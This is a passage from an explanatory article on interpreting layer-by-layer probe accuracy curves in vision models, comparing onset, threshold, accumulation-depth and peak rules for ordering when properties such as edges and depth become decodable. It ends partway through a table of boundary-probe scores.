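# Which property does a vision model represent first? Inferring order from layer-by-layer probe accuracy

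## Reading properties out of a vision model's layers

Layer-wise probing tests what can be predicted about a neural network's input from the numbers inside the network. A vision model turns an image into an output, such as a label or a depth map, through a series of steps called layers. For each layer, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the layer produces to predict a property of the image, such as an object's colour, whether an edge crosses a given spot, or how far away a wall is. They then plot the probes' scores by layer.

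Accuracy curves usually differ in shape from one property to another, and researchers use the shapes to argue that a model represents one property before another, such as edges before depth. But no single point on a curve marks where the model first represents a property. Some researchers order properties by the first layer where accuracy rises above chance, and others by the layer where it reaches its maximum. These two methods can put the same pair of properties in opposite orders.

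### Layers in two kinds of vision model

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one image. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below. Each filter is a grid of weights that produces one weighted sum at every position, and the network then usually sets negative sums to zero. A single unit's output therefore depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. In the first layer of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, the receptive field is a square of 3 by 3 pixels, and it widens with depth until late units cover the whole scene. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) measured how much VGG-16's units convey about the orientation of edges. They had to leave out the first two layers because the receptive fields there are too small for orientation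 to be meaningful. Part of the order in which a convolutional network represents properties therefore comes from its architecture, because no single unit in an early layer can respond to something that requires a view of the whole scene, however the network is trained.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, replaced the sliding filters with a transformer, the design behind modern language models. Their vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector, a patch token. In the Base size with 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16), an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and each becomes a vector of 768 numbers. The network adds a position vector to every token, to mark where the patch was, and puts one extra vector in front, the class token, which corresponds to no patch. Twelve blocks then update all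 197 tokens. A block has two steps. In the attention step each token receives a weighted mix of material from all the tokens, and in the second step a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) works on each token separately. At the end a classifier takes the class token alone as its input. In symbols, with $z_\ell$ for the tokens after block $\ell$ and LN for a rescaling of the tokens before each step:

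$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

The last term in each line matters most for probing, because it means each step adds to a token instead of replacing it. After twelve blocks, a token is its starting vector plus 24 additions. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream, an idea that course notes from the Bau Lab credit to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). "Layer 5" of a vision transformer is the state of the stream after the fifth block. Researchers often count the tokens before any block as layer 0, which makes thirteen places to probe in ViT-B/16.

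Each layer is the previous one plus an update, so neighbouring layers resemble each other and their probe scores tend to move together. Attention spans the whole image from the first block, so the model doesn't impose an order through a gradually widening receptive field, as a convolutional network does.

### Training and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and its usual form. The researcher freezes the finished model, so that nothing in it can change, runs a set of labelled images through it and stores the activations $h_k$ of layer $k$. The probe is a linear classifier on those activations,

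$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ are the only numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the resulting sums into probabilities that add up to one. A linear probe can do nothing except weigh and add. The fitting problem also has no misleading local optima, so a bad score is unlikely to come from a training run that got stuck. The researcher then scores the probe on images that it did not train on, and repeats the whole procedure for the next layer. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model, which measure without disturbing.

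They used the labels that the model itself had trained on, the 1,000 object categories of the ImageNet collection. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose blocks add their output to their input, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, with an almost perfectly steady decline in between. They pointed out that a probe could just as well predict other labels. Researchers can therefore fit probes for two properties and compare the curves to argue about which property the model represents first.

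*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) probes a ViT-B/16 trained only on image classification. One set of probes predicts whether a boundary between regions runs through a patch, and another predicts how far away the patch's contents are. Each linear probe takes a single patch token and has 769 parameters, one weight for each of the token's 768 entries plus an offset. Sanghavi fitted the boundary probes on 200 photographs and tested them on another 200, and fitted the depth probes on 675 indoor scenes and tested them on 654.

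Probes are tested on unseen images because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training images. The risk is worse in convolutional networks, since their layers differ enormously in size. Alain and Bengio estimated that the first few layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, have a few million numbers per image, so they gave each probe a random 1,000 of its layer's numbers. They conceded that this favoured the small layers and that there was no simple fair choice. Vision transformers largely avoid the problem because a token has the same width at every layer.

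A probe's score means little without its chance level, the score it would get if the activations contained no information about the property. For two equally common answers, chance is 50%. In *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), chance was 1/7, or 14.3%, for a probe choosing among seven colours and 4.3% for one choosing among 23 letters. Accuracy can mislead when one label is more common than the other. About 34% of Sanghavi's test patches contain a boundary, so a probe that always answered "no boundary" would be right about 66% of the time. Sanghavi therefore reports average precision, which rewards ranking the boundary patches above the rest and for which a random ranking scores about 0.34. For a quantity such as distance, the baseline is to guess the average every time.

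A property is decodable at a layer when a given probe predicts it better than chance on unseen images. The accuracy curve plots probe accuracy at every layer. Both depend on the probe as well as the model, so a different probe could give a different curve.

### Three meanings of "first"

The claim that a model represents edges first and scene depth second most plainly means that, in the trained model, edges become decodable, or reach their best score, at a lower layer number than scene depth does. This is the only order that a layer-by-layer accuracy curve shows directly.

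"First" could also mean earlier in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) took 37 snapshots of a language model during its early training and averaged probe accuracy over all 16 layers of each. Morally loaded words became decodable at 70% accuracy by training step 1,000, positive or negative sentiment by step 2,000, and whether a sentence was grammatical by step 6,000. Because these figures are averaged over layers, they don't show the depth at which a property is represented, and one that appears early in training could still be in the last layers.

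The most interesting meaning is "computed from", where the model uses its representation of edges to work out depth. This is a causal claim. In a transformer, it would mean that some layer writes edge information into the residual stream and a later layer reads it and uses it to compute depth. Layers in language models do pass information this way. *Talking Heads* traces features that early layers write into small subspaces of the stream and that later layers read out.

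If one property appears in an earlier layer than another, that does not show that the model computes the second from the first. It might compute edges and depth separately from the pixels, with depth taking more steps. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, give a toy example of a model that sorts images by shape and colour. It can separate the shapes in one layer and the colours in the next, or the reverse, and reach the same final representation. One property comes first in either case, but the model computes neither from the other. The reverse inference is a little safer. If a model does compute depth from edges, the edges must be somewhere in its activations beforehand, though perhaps in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or between the two steps of a single block, where hardly anyone probes.

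The dispute over reading rules is about the order in which properties appear across layers. It matters because researchers hope that depth reveals the order of computation. Finding boundaries three layers before distance would be of little interest if the gap had no bearing on how the model works.

### What cannot increase with depth

There is a theorem that limits what "appears at layer 5" can mean. Mutual information, $I(P;H)$, is the number of bits by which knowing the activations $H$ reduces one's uncertainty about the property $P$. The data-processing inequality holds that processing cannot raise it. In a feedforward network, where each layer receives only the output of the one below, this gives

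$$I(P;X) \ \ge\ I(P;H_1) \ \ge\ I(P;H_2) \ \ge\ \dots$$

with $X$ for the image and $H_1, H_2, \dots$ for the layers. No layer holds more information about a property than the image does, and no layer holds more than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio open their account of probes with this point. If the question is whether a photograph shows a lion, there is at most one bit to find, and the pixels already contain whatever part of it there is.

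Yet probe scores rise substantially with depth. They can rise because a linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of a layer's units to a threshold. Suppose two units are each either on or off, and the property is "exactly one of them is on". The two units determine the answer completely, but no weighted sum sorts all four combinations correctly, because if either unit alone pushes the sum past the threshold, both together push it further past. Now suppose the next layer adds a unit that switches on only when both of the others are on. The first unit plus the second, minus twice the new one, equals 1 when exactly one is on and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe at that layer can score 100%. The new unit is a function of the old two, so the layer added no information, but it made the property readable from a weighted sum.

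Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. They fix a set $V$ of predictors that the reader may use and define

$$I_V(H \to P) = H_V(P) - H_V(P \mid H).$$

The first term is the lowest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that any predictor in $V$ achieves without the activations, and the second is the lowest with them. The quantity can grow with depth if $V$ contains only linear predictors, but not if $V$ contains every possible function, because it is then ordinary mutual information. Their example is an encrypted message, which holds as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. A linear probe's score is a rough measure of this usable information.

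In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed that if no two sentences produce identical activations in a language model, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Asking how much information a representation holds is then pointless, because the answer is known before the experiment. They argue that researchers should instead ask how easily the information can be extracted, but admit that nobody had defined "easily" well, except possibly Xu and colleagues.

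The inequality applies to whole layers, but many probes read only part of one. Sanghavi's probes read one patch token at a time. At layer 0 that token contains its own 16 by 16 pixels and a position. Attention then adds information from the other 195 patches, so the token can gain information about the patch's distance. Muratore and colleagues make the same point about single units in VGG-16, whose information about contrast rises until the third convolutional layer and then falls. In these cases, too, the information was already elsewhere in the layer below, and the change was in its location and how a particular probe could access it.

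"Appears at layer 5" can therefore only mean "becomes readable by this probe at layer 5", and even that is often imprecise. Sanghavi writes that boundaries become linearly decodable at layers 5 to 6, but the same probe's average precision is already 0.817 at layer 3, close to its peak of 0.833 at layer 5. The boundaries were plainly decodable before layer 5.

### Rules for reading a curve

Write $M_\ell$ for a property's score at layer $\ell$, with the first layer as layer 1. The onset layer is the first layer at which the property is decodable under a stated rule, in the simplest case

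$$\ell_{\text{onset}} = \min\{\ell : M_\ell > \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ lies just above chance, ideally at a level that probes trained on shuffled labels rarely exceed. Many researchers add a persistence rule: the score must stay above $\tau$ for several consecutive layers, so that one lucky layer does not count.

A fixed threshold uses the same formula, but the researcher picks one round number in advance and applies it to every property. Reblitz-Richardson, for example, defines the onset layer as the first with an accuracy of at least 0.6 on a two-way question. The closer the threshold is to chance, the more this rule resembles the onset above. A high threshold instead finds the first layer where a probe can read the property accurately.

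The peak layer is the layer with the highest score, and the ceiling is that highest score itself. A ceiling is a height, so it gives no order on its own, but the remaining rule depends on it. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, needed a second measure of depth when they probed a network that predicts protein structures, because an onset has nothing to report when a property is decodable from the very first layer. Their accumulation depth is the first layer at which a property has made 90% of its total gain over the first layer:

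$$\ell_{90} = \min\{\ell : M_\ell \ge M_1 + 0.9\,(\max_{k} M_{k} - M_1)\}.$$

Accumulation depth is relative to each property's own gain, so a property with an accuracy ceiling of 74% still has one, as does a property with a ceiling of 97%. Under a fixed threshold of 80%, the first property would have no depth.

An invented example shows how far apart the rules can land. A model has twelve layers, A and B are two yes-or-no properties with a chance level of 50%, and the probes, each of which reads a whole layer, score as follows (in per cent):

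| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 58 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 67 | 69 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 54 | 76 | 92 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 |

Probe accuracy for A starts to rise immediately, but it rises slowly and never gets very high. Accuracy for B barely changes over the first four layers and then jumps. The onset threshold is 55%. Accumulation depth is the first layer where accuracy has made 90% of its total gain over the 50% baseline. A gains 24 points, so its target is 71.6%, which it reaches at layer 9. B gains 47 points, so its target is 92.3%. Its accuracy is a fraction of a point below that at layer 6 and reaches it at layer 7. If several layers tie for the peak, the earliest counts.

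| Reading rule | A | B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset layer (above 55%) | 2 | 5 | A |
| Fixed threshold (70%) | 8 | 5 | B |
| Accumulation depth (90% of the gain) | 9 | 7 | B |
| Peak layer | 11 | 8 | B |

The onset rule places A three layers before B, but every other rule in the table places B first. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because the example contains no noise. A persistence rule would not resolve it either, because both curves stay above 55% once they cross it.

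The majority for B is weaker than it looks, though. A fixed threshold anywhere from 50% to 62% puts A first, 63% or 64% gives a tie, and anything from 65% to 73% puts B first. Reblitz-Richardson uses 60% for layers and 70% for training steps. Both are sensible choices, but they would give opposite orders on these two curves. The order by accumulation depth also flips if the criterion is half of the gain instead of nine tenths, with A arriving at layer 4 and B at layer 5. Peak layers are a weak measure because curves flatten near the top. B scores 97% at three layers in a row, so calling layer 8 its peak is a convention. Real curves flatten too. Sanghavi places the best depth score at layer 8, with an average error of 0.0875 (where 1 stands for ten metres), but the error at layer 5 is the same to four decimal places.

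B also shows that a score at chance proves little about how much information a layer contains. By Fano's inequality, a probe that is right 97% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no question must have access to at least 0.8 bits of information about the answer. Layer 8 therefore contains at least 0.8 of the 1 bit there is to know about B. All of that information came through layer 1, so layer 1 must contain at least as much, even though the linear probe there scores at chance. The change between layers 4 and 6 was in how the information is encoded.

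Researchers who order properties by onset, as Rahimimovassagh and colleagues do, conclude that this model represents A first, because they take the question to be when information becomes available, not where probe accuracy is highest. Those who order properties by peak accuracy, as Sanghavi does, conclude that B comes first, because they count a property as represented only once the model has put it into its most readable form. Others reject the question as posed, because an order in depth need not be an order in which one property is computed from another. Mahaut and Baroni's toy case shows this with a model that can sort by shape and colour in either order.

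## The case for the first layer above chance

The case for onsets is that later layers could use a property before probe accuracy for it peaks. A layer that computes depth from edges needs the edges to be available, but not at their most readable. Accuracy for edges might keep rising for another six layers because the model sharpens them for some other purpose. The peak layer would then mark the end of the sharpening, long after the model had used the edges to compute depth.

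Later layers also can't change a property's onset. The peak layer and the accumulation depth both depend on the curve's maximum, which may occur much later. Suppose the invented twelve-layer model stopped after layer 6. A and B would still have onsets at layers 2 and 5, but both would peak at layer 6 and have an accumulation depth of 6. B would no longer come first under those two rules, even though layers 1 to 6 had not changed.

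The other complaint about peaks, from Rahimimovassagh and colleagues, is that the highest of 48 noisy scores is too high because it was picked for being the highest. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at each of twelve layers, and each measurement has an independent error of about 2 points. The highest of the twelve scores will be about 83% on average, and which layer it comes from will be random.

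Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this inflation in networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp. For 36 combinations of model, training and task, they chose the best layer once by its test score and once by its score on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and 0.191 in the worst case, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 9 of the 36, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the final one only because the layer was chosen on test data.

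The inflation can be much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers of each model and found an average inflation between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. Researchers can also remove the inflation by choosing the layer on validation data, as Jeon and colleagues did. But they cannot reliably choose this way when several layers are nearly tied, and for a claim about order, an unstable choice of layer is a bigger problem than an inflated score. Two runs of one EEG model gave different best layers because of near ties, and the apparent benefit of training was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

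Taking the first layer above a threshold also means picking from many noisy scores, and a careless version can do worse than taking the peak. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) probes language models as they work through problems about code, and records the first layer at which the probe predicts the correct answer. A random guess is right about one time in ten, so a probe that guessed independently at seven layers would have a better than even chance of being right at least once. The paper checks for such early false positives. The probe's confidence in the correct answer starts near chance and rises through the layers where these first correct predictions occur, which suggests that they are not all luck.

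A very high threshold would also exclude nearly all false positives caused by noise. *Inside the Loop* (2026) probes small transformers for the intermediate steps of a calculation, and counts a step as decodable only where the probe's accuracy is at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. But a property could be readable well above chance for many layers before it reached that threshold, so the rule no longer identifies the first layer where the information is available.

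### A threshold calibrated on shuffled labels

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues wanted a threshold close to chance and a known rate of false alarms. Their model, Boltz-1, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with the small molecules that bind to it, so it is not a vision model. They first tried its successor, Boltz-2, but the public weights file lacked 128 parameters that the code expects. The software fills in missing parameters with random numbers, so the model still runs and its activations look normal. The activations are partly noise, however, and this would not be detectable with any rule for reading accuracy curves.

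The method carries over to vision because the protein and vision set-ups are structured alike and the onset rule uses only probe scores by layer. Boltz-1 keeps a vector for each amino acid in the protein, and 48 blocks update those vectors by addition, much as a vision transformer's blocks update its patch tokens. The probe takes one amino acid's vector and predicts whether that amino acid lines a pocket where a small molecule binds, as about one in fifteen do. Sanghavi's boundary experiment has the same design, with an image in place of the protein, patches in place of amino acids and boundaries in place of pockets.

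To calibrate the threshold, the researchers first shuffle the pocket labels among the amino acids of each protein and refit the probe from scratch. Each protein keeps its number of pocket positions, but the labels are no longer related to the activations. For images, the equivalent is to shuffle the boundary labels among the 196 patches of each photograph. Shuffling across the whole collection would also even out differences between images with many boundaries and images with few. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues argue that this would make the shuffled scores a poor match for the real task and set the threshold too low.

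They repeat this 100 times, using each shuffle at all 48 layers. Each shuffle therefore produces a whole accuracy curve for the case where there is nothing to find, which they call a null trajectory. A fresh shuffle at every layer would give the same spread of scores at each layer, but it would remove any tendency for neighbouring layers to score high together by chance, and a rule that counts consecutive layers depends on that tendency.

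The threshold comes from sorting the null scores at each layer. With $B$ shuffles and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold $\tau_\ell$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $B$ null scores, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(B+1) \rceil.$$

For 100 shuffles and a 5% false-positive rate, $k$ is 95.95 rounded up, so the threshold is the 96th-lowest shuffled score. If the real labels were as uninformative as the shuffled ones, the real score would be equally likely to fall into any of the 101 slots around the 100 sorted scores. Only 5 of those slots lie above the threshold, so a single layer passes by chance at most 5/101 of the time (4.95%).

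Each layer gets its own threshold because a probe might fit noise more easily at some depths than at others. In Boltz-1 this hardly mattered, since the thresholds varied by only about 0.003 across the 48 layers within each group of proteins. But they were about 0.016 above the theoretical chance level, the score a random ranking would get, which was between 0.065 and 0.079. Using that level as the threshold would have set it too low.

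The onset is then the first layer of the earliest run of five that all clear their own thresholds:

$$\ell_{\text{onset}} = \min\{\ell : M_{\ell+j} > \tau_{\ell+j} \ \text{ for } j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4\}.$$

The five layers must be adjacent in the model. If a researcher probes only every fourth layer, a run of five probed layers can skip layers where the score fell below the threshold. If no run of five exists, the researchers treat the onset as unresolved rather than assigning it to the last layer.

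Finally, they measure how often the whole rule finds a false onset. They remove one null trajectory, rebuild the thresholds from the other 99, and apply the rule to the one they removed. Any onset it yields is false by construction. They repeat this for each trajectory, and the share with an onset is the false-positive rate. If the tested trajectory were left in, its own high scores would help raise the thresholds it has to clear, and the estimated rate would be too low.

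### Why three layers in a row are not enough

False-positive rates say nothing about whether the rule puts a real onset in the right place, and in a real model nobody knows the right place. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues therefore tested the rule on artificial data before they looked at Boltz-1. They generated 200 fake proteins with activations at 65 stages, and added a pocket signal that was zero before a chosen stage and rose smoothly after it. The rest of the activations was noise, which followed

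$$\epsilon_\ell = \rho\,\epsilon_{\ell-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_\ell,$$

where $\eta_\ell$ is fresh noise at each stage. With $\rho = 0$ the stages are independent. With $\rho = 0.9$ each stage inherits most of its noise from the one before, as it might in a residual stream, and the correlation takes more than six stages to fall by half.

The table shows the onset for each kind of signal, with intervals in brackets. The researchers got the intervals by resampling the proteins and recalculating the onset each time.

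| Signal | Starts at | 3 in a row, ρ = 0 | 3 in a row, ρ = 0.9 | 5 in a row, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 20 (14–20) | 20 (0–21) | 20 (20–21) |
| Strong, early | 5 | 5 (5–5) | 5 (0–5) | 5 (1–5) |
| Weak | 20 | 22 (0–23) | **1** (0–22) | 20 (0–22) |
| None | – | unresolved | unresolved | unresolved |

With correlated noise, the three-layer rule put the weak signal's onset at stage 1, nineteen stages before the signal began. The five-layer rule correctly put it at stage 20. The table gives one onset per configuration rather than an average over many simulated data sets, so the nineteen-stage error is an example of how badly the three-layer rule can fail, not an estimate of its usual error.

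A persistence rule works only if layers rarely pass by luck one after another. If layers were independent, three given layers would all pass a 5% threshold by luck once in 8,000 times. But neighbouring layers of a transformer contain mostly the same numbers, so if the labels happen to line up with an irrelevant feature of the activations at one layer, the probe will find it at the next layer too. If neighbouring scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, a layer that follows a lucky pass will also pass by luck about 63% of the time, instead of 5%. Three such passes in a row are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The weak signal was especially vulnerable to this because its curve stayed between 0.122 and 0.164, and the threshold was 0.132, so a little shared luck was enough to lift a whole run of stages over it. Testing each layer separately does not reveal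 the problem, because each layer still has the correct 5% error rate.

Neuroscientists knew about this before anyone applied it to layers. In *Analyzing Event-Related Transients*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Clifford and McNally (2020) simulated recordings of brain activity with no real response and looked for runs of significant time points. Requiring three points in a row left too many false alarms, while requiring five brought them down to the intended rate or below. But five points were exactly one period of the filter that had smoothed the signal, so five isn't a general threshold. They advise matching the length of the run to how long the noise stays correlated.

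The resampling intervals were only partly useful as a warning. Every resample of the weak signal produced an onset, so nothing suggested that the rule had failed. The interval did run from stage 0 to stage 22, which is a reason to doubt the reported onset at stage 1. (That is about a third of the 65 stages, although the paper's introduction describes it as almost the entire stack.) Yet the interval was just as wide under the five-layer rule, when the onset was exactly right. A wide interval shows that the data leave the onset uncertain, but it can't show whether the reported layer is wrong. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues conclude that an onset with such a wide interval should count as unresolved even when the rule returns a layer. By that standard, their recovery of the weak signal at stage 20 is also unresolved.

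The results for the strong signal were the opposite. The three-layer rule gave the correct onset, but the interval ran from layer 0 to layer 21. Requiring five layers narrowed the interval to layers 20 to 21. Reporting only the onset would have hidden this weakness in the three-layer rule.

The false-positive rates on Boltz-1 itself are better evidence for the longer run, because they don't depend on how realistic the artificial noise was. The middle column gives the range across four groups of test proteins. The right-hand column is calculated assuming 48 independent layers and a 5% threshold.

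| Layers in a row | Null trajectories with an onset | If layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 2 | 22–32% | 11% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5–9% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4–7% | 0.001% |

A researcher who took the first layer above the threshold as the onset would find one in about seven out of ten curves that contain no signal. Requiring three layers in a row above the threshold still gives a false-positive rate two to three times the intended 5%, and more than twenty times the rate expected if layers were independent. Requiring five gives a rate close to 5%. With only 100 null trajectories, each rate is uncertain by a few percentage points, so we can't confidently choose between four and five layers, but we can rule out three.

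Vision transformers probably have the same problem. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026), the activations of adjacent layers have an average correlation of 0.81 in a small vision transformer and 0.84 in a Base-sized one, not far below the 0.9 of the artificial test. The correlation probably also varies between layers. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds that layers form contiguous groups, with high similarity within a group and less across its borders, so a lucky run could last for a whole group.

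Conversely, a rule that requires five good layers in a row could miss a property in a convolutional network if a probe can read it at one layer and not at the next. Mahaut and Baroni trained probes for single ImageNet categories and found that accuracy changes smoothly from layer to layer in a vision transformer but can be erratic in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. In their most extreme example, accuracy for one category reaches 100% early, drops to 50% for a few layers and then keeps jumping back up. Chance runs are less of a worry with such a curve.

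Requiring a run of five layers also works less well in shallow models. Five layers are about a tenth of Boltz-1, but ViT-B/16 has only layers 0 to 12, so the last possible run starts at layer 8. A property that first became readable in any of the last four blocks could never have an onset, however strong it was. Anyone who uses the rule on a model of that size should choose the run length from the model's own null trajectories before looking at the real curves. Otherwise, they could use the table of error rates to pick the run length that gives the result they prefer.

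### When every layer is above chance

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues built the rule to compare groups of proteins, not properties. They sorted 534 test proteins into four groups by whether Boltz-1's training data could have included a similar protein family and whether it could have included a similar pocket. They expected pockets to become decodable at a later layer in proteins new in both respects than in proteins familiar in both.

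The onset was the first block in all four groups. Scores were above the threshold at all 48 blocks, and after block one even the lowest group scored more than twice what a random ranking would get. Because the onsets did not differ, the researchers could not order the groups by the main measurement they had committed to in advance. They took their first measurement after the first block, so they can't tell whether that block made the pockets readable or whether they were already readable in its input. They reported the comparison as uninformative and did not redefine the onset to get an answer.

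The researchers had to compare the groups by accumulation depth, a back-up measure they had chosen when they had seen the results for only one group. Counting the first block as 0, the groups reached 90% of their gain at blocks 14, 15, 17 and 22. The last was the group with a familiar protein family but an unfamiliar pocket. It remained last when the researchers gave the probe other parts of the model's activations, but the order of the other three changed. None of these depths has an interval around it. Accumulation depth also depends on the maximum of the curve, as the researchers point out, so noise in the maximum affects it too. Their best argument for using onsets had been that maxima are unreliable.

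The problem with protein pockets also arises elsewhere. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) probes Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, for the type of task it is working on. A probe that reads all 4,096 numbers in a layer's vector scores 100% at every one of the 32 layers, apparently because the wording of the prompts gives the answer away. No threshold can extract an order from that curve. Simple visual properties should often behave in the same way. The average redness of a patch is a weighted sum of its pixels, and so is the pixels' contribution to each entry of a patch token at layer 0, so a linear probe can usually recover redness before the first block. If texture and brightness are also readable there, all three tie at layer 0. Onsets can separate them from a property that becomes readable at layer 6, but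 can't put the three in order. *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (Rousselet, 2024) proposes defining an onset in brain recordings as a lasting absence followed by a lasting presence, and by that definition these properties have no onset.

Two signals that start at the same stage can have different measured onsets, because the weaker one takes longer to cross a threshold. In the artificial test with independent stages, the strong and the weak signal both started at stage 20, but the rule put the weak one at 22. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues expected unfamiliar proteins to have weaker signals as well as later ones, so they saw that a difference in strength could be mistaken for a delay. They planned to simulate pairs of signals that differed only in strength, and to claim a difference in timing only if the measured gap was larger than the simulated one. The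 measured gap was zero, so they never had to apply this test. Edges and depth will rarely give equally strong signals, so comparing them requires such a check. A small test set can delay an onset in a similar way.

A probe may also beat chance at an early layer by using features other than the property it is meant to detect. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) probes for which parts of an image belong to a foreground object and which to the background. On natural photographs, probes on early layers beat chance. The same probes score around chance on synthetic images that test whether they have learned robust cues to the foreground, such as convex outlines. The paper concludes that the early probes relied on features that merely tend to accompany foreground objects in photographs. A calibrated threshold does not rule out this error, because the early activations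 do predict the labels on photographs. The onset moves to a later layer only when the test images remove those accompanying features.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues describe the onset their rule measures as "a property of what a fixed readout can recover", not the moment when information comes into existence.

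## The case for the peak and the ceiling

Researchers who order properties by their peaks think that recovering a property from a layer is not enough to show that the model represents it. Activations can vary with a property as a by-product of some other computation, and a probe will then beat chance even though the model does not represent the property. Sanghavi also ran the boundary probes on a vision transformer with random weights. From layer 3 on, their average precision was about 0.60, compared with 0.34 for a random ranking. A threshold calibrated on shuffled labels would therefore give this network an onset for boundaries, although it never learned to detect them.

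Researchers who use peaks look instead for the layer where a property is most explicit, meaning easiest for a simple probe to read.

### From scattered traces to an explicit signal

The best evidence that "explicit" means more than "higher score" comes from video models. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues probed V-JEPA 2, a family of video transformers that learned by predicting the content of hidden parts of a clip, and VideoMAE-v2, which learned by filling in missing pixels. One set of probes classified clips as physically possible or impossible. In the impossible clips, an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone or a path suddenly reverses. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) in the early layers, then climbed to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through. Joseph and colleagues call this stretch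 the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the model and fell towards the output.

They then generated 392 clips of a single rolling ball, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only from the emergence zone on. The reason for this delay supports the case for the peak. Before the zone, information about direction was scattered over the frame, and no single patch held enough of it. A probe on the average of all patches could combine these traces and get a moderate score. The model then turned the local traces into a signal available across the frame. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer model, single patches became sufficient, and around the same depth, probes trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

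An onset rule applied to the averaged patches could place direction several layers before this change. Whether that is a mistake depends on what "represents" means, but a later layer could not have read the ball's direction from a single patch at the layer the rule picks.

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether the layers of the zone build this signal or just pass it on. In those layers only, they blocked attention between nearby patches in nearby frames. The $R^2$ for direction, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy on possible and impossible clips fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while accuracy at recognising ImageNet objects fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. The zone's local attention therefore helps to produce the direction signal.

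All of this is better evidence for the jump than for the peak. Information goes from scattered to widely available a third of the way through the model, while accuracy on the possible-or-impossible task is highest some layers later. Joseph and colleagues report no comparable change at the peak. The choice of rule also matters less when the curve is steep, because a high fixed threshold and accumulation depth will both give a layer at or near the jump.

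The zone is not universal either. It appears in the largest VideoMAE-v2 but does not emerge reliably in the smaller versions. However, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reproduces the V-JEPA result and finds a similar pattern in three video diffusion models, which generate clips by removing noise step by step. In those models, probes performed poorly in the early blocks and best at intermediate depth.

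### Boundaries and depth in one vision transformer

Sanghavi uses peaks to order two properties of still images, boundaries and distance. The boundary labels come from BSDS500, a collection of photographs in which several people traced the outlines. A patch counts as a boundary patch if any of its 256 pixels lies on an outline that most of these people agreed on. The distances come from NYU Depth V2, a collection of indoor scenes with measured depth. Sanghavi chose these properties because a boundary depends on contrast between neighbouring patches, while distance depends on cues from the whole scene, such as converging walls and the size of the furniture. If the two peaked at different layers, the offset would measure how many extra layers of communication between patches the model needs to get from local structure to the scene's layout.

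Sanghavi fitted a linear probe and an MLP probe (a neural network with one hidden layer and about 197,000 weights) at each of the 13 layers of both the trained model and the untrained copy, for a total of 52 probes per property. The table gives the published scores for the trained model. The shares of gain are calculated from these scores, with layer 0 as 0% and the best score as 100%.

| Layer | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
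|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, linear (average precision) | 0.456 | 0.817 | – | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.803 | 0.617 |
| Share of gain | 0% | 96% | – | 100% | >99% | 92% | 43% |
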